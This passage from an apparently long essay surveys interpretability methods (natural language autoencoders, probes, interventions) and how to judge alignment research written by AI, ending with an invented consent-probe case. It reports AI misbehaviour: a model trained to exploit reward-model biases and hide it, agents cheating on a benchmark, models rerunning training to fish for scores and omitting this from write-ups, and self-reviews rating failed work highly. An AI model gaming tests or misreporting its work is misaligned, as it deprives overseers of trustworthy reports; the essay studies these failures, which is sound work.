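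Good prediction doesn't require a mapping. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved substantially on new kinds of cases even though nobody had identified the internal states behind these predictions.

### Descriptions in words

One of the tools in that test was the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this tool uses an English description in place of a sparse autoencoder's features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation, h, into text, and another to turn the text back into an activation, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖².

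This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on ordinary summaries. The finished versions for three Claude models captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. To check that the text was not a secret code, they paraphrased it, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The rebuilt activations were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

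They also checked the claims in the descriptions against the input. Many claims were false, and the rate did not fall with training. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. These checks apply only to claims about the text, and claims about what the model is "thinking" may be more or less reliable.

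Independent evidence supported some of those claims too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions flagged more than 5% of conversations even though suspicion never appeared in the model's own text. In one test, however, suspicion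 appeared more often in the model's text than in the descriptions. The researchers conclude that the measurements move in the right direction, but not that a score of 20% means a 20% suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies the same problem with a specially altered model. It tests ten probes built on the original model, fixing the layer each one reads before applying it to the altered model.

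Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions with known answers, such as when an old book was written. Qwen usually did better from the descriptions than from the text, so the descriptions contained something it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might gain little from the descriptions.

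All the scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the scores for dating books and for naming the technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem fell, even though the rebuilt activations kept improving. Planted features show the same gap between reconstruction and recovery. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description can help rebuild an activation in ways that don't help an auditor, such as quoting the input. They trained a network to rebuild activations from just the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text, without a description. It captured 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for a version that used descriptions full of quotations.

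When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. Using this reward only for a short period at the end improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

A simpler test uses a secret word. Researchers train a model to give hints about the word without saying it, then check whether a description reveals it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's and describes the difference. These descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, but the method did less well than the best alternatives at detecting models in which narrow training had caused broad misbehaviour.

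A description method should also beat a simple search. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives a language model a database of activations and the texts they came from, with tools to add, subtract and compare the activations. This approach requires no newly trained interpreter, and it matched or beat trained methods on several tasks, including finding secrets.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the models that score AI answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An investigator with the descriptions could find this objective without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Given only the early training data, the investigator could find the documents by searching,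 and the descriptions added nothing.

The network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the invented study in its own weights. When it named the study, it may have drawn partly on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. Swapping in a different activation can help distinguish these possibilities. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such swaps to check that a readout depends on the state it is supposed to describe.

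### Changing the mapped state

A description, like a probe, can be accurate about a state that the model never uses, so researchers also test it by changing the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, made similar changes to related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. The next line often ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

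The change might have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, without altering a plan. To test a case where this explanation fails, the researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random change. Neither word names a number, so the effect had to go through something else in the model.

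Even this result has more than one explanation. A general sense of penalty risk might make the model follow the user's request more closely without changing what it represents about even numbers. Applying the same change to a prompt with no reward formula would test this. If the model also followed the request more closely there, the change would have worked through a side effect.

*AuditBench* contains an example of such a side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a direction for honesty from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and added it to the activations of the models under audit. The models often admitted to misconduct, as honest models would, but much of the misconduct was not real. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

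A good intervention on a concept should change what the concept implies and leave other things alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied standard scores for this to planted features and showed that the scores can be unreliable. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then removes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

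Chanin included a perfect set of features, taken from the planted ones, but it ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on this score. The table shows how each of three scores correlated with how closely the autoencoders' features matched the planted ones. The number of features is how many the test removes or, for probing, how many the probe may use.

| Score | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
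| Removing a probe's bias | 0.65 (10 features) | −0.64 (500) |
| Damaging one probe but not related ones | −0.03 (10) | 0.60 (500) |
| Detecting a planted feature with a probe | 0.70 (1) | 0.49 (16) |

When 500 features were removed, better autoencoders scored worse at removing bias. This may be because a perfect set has one feature per concept, so nearly all the removed features have nothing to do with the bias. On a real language model, both removal scores also fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. The probing score was more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the feature.

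### An order of use

A researcher who has a claimed mapping can start by comparing it with results from random networks and shuffled labels, which takes little work, and then use planted features to test the method that produced it. The prediction test comes next because a mapping that doesn't improve on predictions made from the conversation alone may not be worth further work. Interventions require the researcher to have identified a specific state to change, and full audits require models trained for the purpose.

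| Check | Scale of published tests | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations with planted features | 15 to 20 minutes per autoencoder on one H100 processor | The method's ability to find even simple features | Whether real concepts are as simple |
| Predicting the effects of prompt edits | $1 to $2 to investigate each behaviour | The claim that the mapping adds to what the conversation shows | Which of several concepts that fit the behaviour is the right one |
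| Changing the mapped state | Repeated answers with the claimed change and with random changes | The claim that the behaviour depends on this state | Whether the change worked through a side effect |
| Auditing models with planted secrets | 896 investigations per tool in *AuditBench* | The claim that the tool helps an investigator | Whether ordinary concepts are as easy to find |

The order of the tests should depend on their purpose. Someone who plans to suppress a behaviour by changing a state needs to run the intervention test first, and on many unrelated tasks, to detect side effects. Someone who wants a warning about hidden objectives can skip that test at first, since a state that the model doesn't use may still reveal what the model has learned. They should instead audit models that acquired their secrets in several different ways, because a tool that helps an investigator with one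 kind of model may worsen their results with another.

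## How to judge conceptual research written by an AI

An AI system can run most of the tests described so far and write up the results itself. A reader then has to judge the paper's argument as well as its numbers. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why judging such work is harder than judging human work, even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If reviewers catch arithmetic errors but miss bad definitions, training removes only the arithmetic errors. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal, might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. Future papers may also depend on concepts that no person has. To understand a paper that proposes a mapping from AI concepts to human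 concepts, a reviewer would then already need such a mapping.

The remaining reason is that papers by copies of one model tend to share the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent might conclude that the chance of scheming is 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there may be a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. If the chance of scheming is 50% in that case, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%. The first estimate would then be too low by a factor of about a hundred, even if no single paper contained a mistake.

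### Experiment, proof or neither

How serious these problems are depends on what a reviewer can check. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, experiments or formal methods such as proofs limit which answers are acceptable. When people judge conceptual research, they have neither, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where experts have disagreed for a long time.

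Carlsmith divides research by what checks are available, not by the kind of thinking involved. Einstein needed a conceptual breakthrough to arrive at relativity, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions.

Ontology identification involves formal, empirical and conceptual claims. Lean checked Lorell's theorem, and researchers can score sparse autoencoders against planted features, but so far neither experiment nor proof has shown that natural latents are the right definition of a concept. Carlsmith lists the ARC report about the diamond in the vault as conceptual research. He also points out that claims can become testable, as some purely theoretical ideas about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough for experiments. A reader can therefore identify which claims in a conceptual paper an experiment or a proof could settle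 now, and put less trust in the rest.

He is fairly hopeful that automated experiments will help with the rest. For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people find them. This would test a method of review on cases where the researchers already know the answer.

### Research that comes with a score

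Anthropic has had good results with automated researchers on problems that have a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one. The stronger model stood in for a future AI system that knows more than its human supervisors. If the teacher scores W, the student scores S after the lessons, and the student could score C with ideal training, the share of the gap recovered is

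(S − W) / (C − W)

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the share is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum and getting scores from a remote server. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and worked less well on code, where it scored 0.47. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement.

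Some of the agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student give that answer and bypassed the teacher. The researchers still understood the methods, so they were able to disqualify such entries. Anthropic warns that later models might produce an "alien science" that people can't verify.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a larger study from August 2026 of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model and tested them on three to five benchmarks. Each method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap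 on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 attempts.

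Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem in the vault example. Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

A much larger experiment had similar strengths and weaknesses. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents from 35 laboratories that wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments used fairly small language models, so others could check a result by running the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly withdrew or amended a claim before their studies came out. But the agents had few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026)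 reports that they still needed human guidance.

Models do less well on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. An earlier, similar test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

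Weak judgement does more damage in conceptual research than in research with a benchmark, where an agent can see from its score that its first method has failed. In conceptual research, an agent whose first definition sounds right has no reason to try another.

### Signs that a claim cannot fail

Readers often can't tell whether a conceptual claim is true, but they can look for signs that it is unfalsifiable.

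One sign of weak conceptual research is a claim that fits every possible result. Suppose an AI-written paper claims that a model represents consent "in a context-sensitive way". If a certain state is active when a patient agrees to surgery, the paper counts this as support, and if the state is inactive, the paper attributes this to the context. Harwood made a similar complaint about the natural abstraction hypothesis. A reviewer can check for this problem by giving several people the theory and two sets of results, the real ones and a reversed copy, and asking which set the theory predicts. If they can't do better than chance, the theory doesn't rule out either set.

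Readers may have to think of the excluded result themselves. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. It found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect.

A test can also exclude too little. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

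A definition that changes after every counterexample is another warning sign. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this in the history of a theorem about solids with flat faces. The theorem says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender can save the theorem by declaring that a hollow solid isn't a polyhedron, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. An AI system can do this within seconds of each objection, and the final draft won't show how often it happened. Readers should ask for every dated version of the definition, then test the latest one on cases collected by someone who hasn't seen it. If it fails as often as the earlier versions would have, the revisions have only dealt with the known counterexamples.

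An author may also choose the test after seeing the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Neither came close, and both reran nearly identical training, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of this kind.

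Trying many methods can mislead even when nobody cheats. If random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally useless methods will look about 8 points better than it is. A reader can ask for the full list of attempts and for one new test of the winner on fresh data. Chen and colleagues also made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, and their system prevented any changes after the results were known.

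Sometimes an AI reports a result that a control would also have produced. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Easy questions that needed equally long answers would have exposed the mistake, because the models would have failed those too. For a paper about concepts, a reviewer can give the AI author activations from a trained network and from a random one, without saying which is which, and ask for a paper on each. If the AI is equally confident in both papers, its confidence is not evidence about the trained network.

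Approval from other AI systems is weak evidence if they share the author's weights. If five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance may be close to 30%. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) found that agents reviewing their own work mostly gave it high ratings, even when it had failed. The monitor in the August study also ran on the same model as the researchers it was checking. But its task was easier than judging a concept, because it mainly compared code with rules and a written description.

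A group of reviewers can be tested by inserting 100 known errors into similar papers and counting how many each reviewer finds. Five reviewers who find the same 70 errors and miss the same 30 are no more useful than one. Some of the reviewers should be people, because Evans found that automated judges agreed only weakly with experts. Wentworth points out that he can usually check whether a model is right about a flaw it names in a theory, but when it reports that the theory looks good, he can't check that nothing is missing. So readers can follow up on the objections in an AI review and largely disregard its praise.

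In mathematical work, the theorem may be weaker than the prose around it suggests. One contributor, for example, proved a bound for weak natural latents but had meant to prove it for strong ones. An AI system could write in its abstract that every capable mind must share our concept of consent, when its theorem shows only that anyone can compute a certain variable from any latent that mediates between two observations. A variable that never changes also fits this description. A reader can catch such a gap by replacing each technical term in the theorem with its definition and looking for the most trivial object that satisfies the result. If a constant satisfies it, the theorem doesn't support the claim in the abstract.

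An AI may introduce new terms that add no new predictions. Both models in the study by Owen and Bye described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had used. If the paper includes an experiment, a reviewer can rerun it without the mechanism. Otherwise, the reviewer can rewrite the paper in ordinary words and list the predictions that disappear. If none disappear, the new terms didn't add any.

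A novel method still needs this check. Chen and colleagues ran extra agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel. The resulting method for reducing power-seeking did much better in simulated conversations than the usual one, but the method for reducing sycophancy did worse.

### Room for early theory

If readers applied these checks strictly, they would reject good early theories. Wentworth runs experiments to find answers, not to persuade others, and there is a similar case for leaving early theory informal. Its definitions are probably wrong, and making a wrong definition precise wastes effort. For example, a Lean proof of his early theorems about infinite distances would have made them more certain but no more useful.

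He also argued, in reply to Carlsmith, that ordinary science depends on informal thinking. He had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the two experiments would only have confirmed both figures. He thought one experiment had instead measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, and seeing this required questioning what the experiment measured. Carlsmith agreed that science involves much thinking of this kind, but replied that researchers could probably test the explanation once someone had proposed it.

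Lakatos proposed judging a research programme, meaning a series of theories built around the same core ideas, by its record over time. This lets researchers be patient with a theory without accepting it forever. They may adjust the surrounding assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressing if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures afterwards. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos accepted that people could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record.

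The same approach works for a theory written by an AI. A reader can tolerate rough definitions and keep a dated list of predictions that the theory makes and its rivals don't. If a worthless theory made ten independent yes-or-no predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, the chance of it getting at least eight right would be 56/1,024, or about 5%.

But an AI system can produce a hundred such theories in an afternoon, and about five of them would reach eight by luck. The list therefore has to include the theories that the system abandoned. This problem is much smaller for a human theorist who spends years on one idea. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. For both reasons, people deciding whether to rely on a theory should require successful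 predictions sooner if an AI wrote it than if a human did.

### An invented claim about consent

This case and its numbers are invented. An AI doing research on a medical chatbot reports, "We have located the model's concept of consent." It trained a linear probe on each of the chatbot's 32 layers, using scenes that a lawyer had labelled according to a hospital's written rules. The best probe matched the lawyer's labels in 94% of 1,000 test scenes, half of which involved valid consent. Three copies of the AI researcher reviewed the paper and found no faults, but their reviews add very little support for the claim.

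Before checking the claim, a human team writes down a rival explanation, that the probe detects whether the patient says yes. In 960 of the 1,000 scenes, the patient says yes exactly when there is valid consent, so a perfect detector of the word "yes" would have scored 96%. The original test therefore couldn't distinguish the two explanations. The team then runs five checks.

| Check | Result | Comparison |
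|---|---|---|
| New scenes, with the layer fixed in advance | 91% of 1,000 correct | 94% in the paper |
| The same method on a chatbot with random weights | 81% correct | 91% with trained weights |
| Scenes where consent and saying yes differ | 62 of 200 match consent | 138 of 200 match saying yes |
| Forecasting the chatbot's advice with the probe's output | 316 of 400 correct | 312 of 400 without it |
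| Removing the mapped state | Advice changes in 120 of 200 scenes | 14 of 200 for a random change |

The small drop on new scenes is about what one would expect after choosing the best of 32 layers, so the basic result still holds, but the random chatbot's score weakens it considerably. Guessing would be right half the time. Of the 41 percentage points above that, training accounts for 10. The other 31 required no training, presumably because the words "agreed" and "refused" are enough to sort many of the scenes.

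The 200 scenes in the third check refute the claim as the AI researcher stated it. In half of them, a patient says yes after a doctor has lied about the risks. In the other half, a patient silently holds out an arm for a vaccination. Two lawyers labelled the scenes separately, and the team kept only the scenes that both lawyers labelled the same way. If the probe had detected consent as accurately as it appeared to on the ordinary scenes, it would have matched about 182 of the 200 labels. Random guessing would have matched about 100, give or take 7. The probe matched 62, because it mostly followed the word "yes".

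For the forecasting check, a separate model predicted whether the chatbot would advise a doctor to go ahead. Adding the probe's output corrected 22 of the model's forecasts and made 18 correct ones wrong. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6, so the net gain of 4 is no evidence that the probe helps.

The AI researcher's best result comes from the last check. When the team removed the state in scenes where a patient said yes, the chatbot often stopped advising the doctor to go ahead, while a random change of the same size rarely had this effect. The team then tried the same removal on 200 stories in which someone asks whether it is raining and a friend says yes. In 110 of them, the chatbot reported that the friend had said no. The state affects the chatbot's advice about treatment, but its effects aren't specific to consent.

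After these checks, a reader can believe that the chatbot has a state that responds mainly to someone saying yes, that training strengthened this state, and that the chatbot uses it when giving advice. "Saying yes" is only the best description so far, since it fits 138 of the 200 difficult scenes. The reader shouldn't believe that this state is the chatbot's concept of consent. They also can't conclude that the chatbot lacks such a concept, because the AI researcher searched only with linear probes on single layers.

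The probe would be dangerous for a hospital that wants a warning when a patient hasn't really consented, because it registered consent for 74 of the 100 patients whose doctors had lied to them. The AI researcher might reply that it meant "consent as the patient expresses it", but that is a new definition adopted after a counterexample, and the team would need new scenes to test it.
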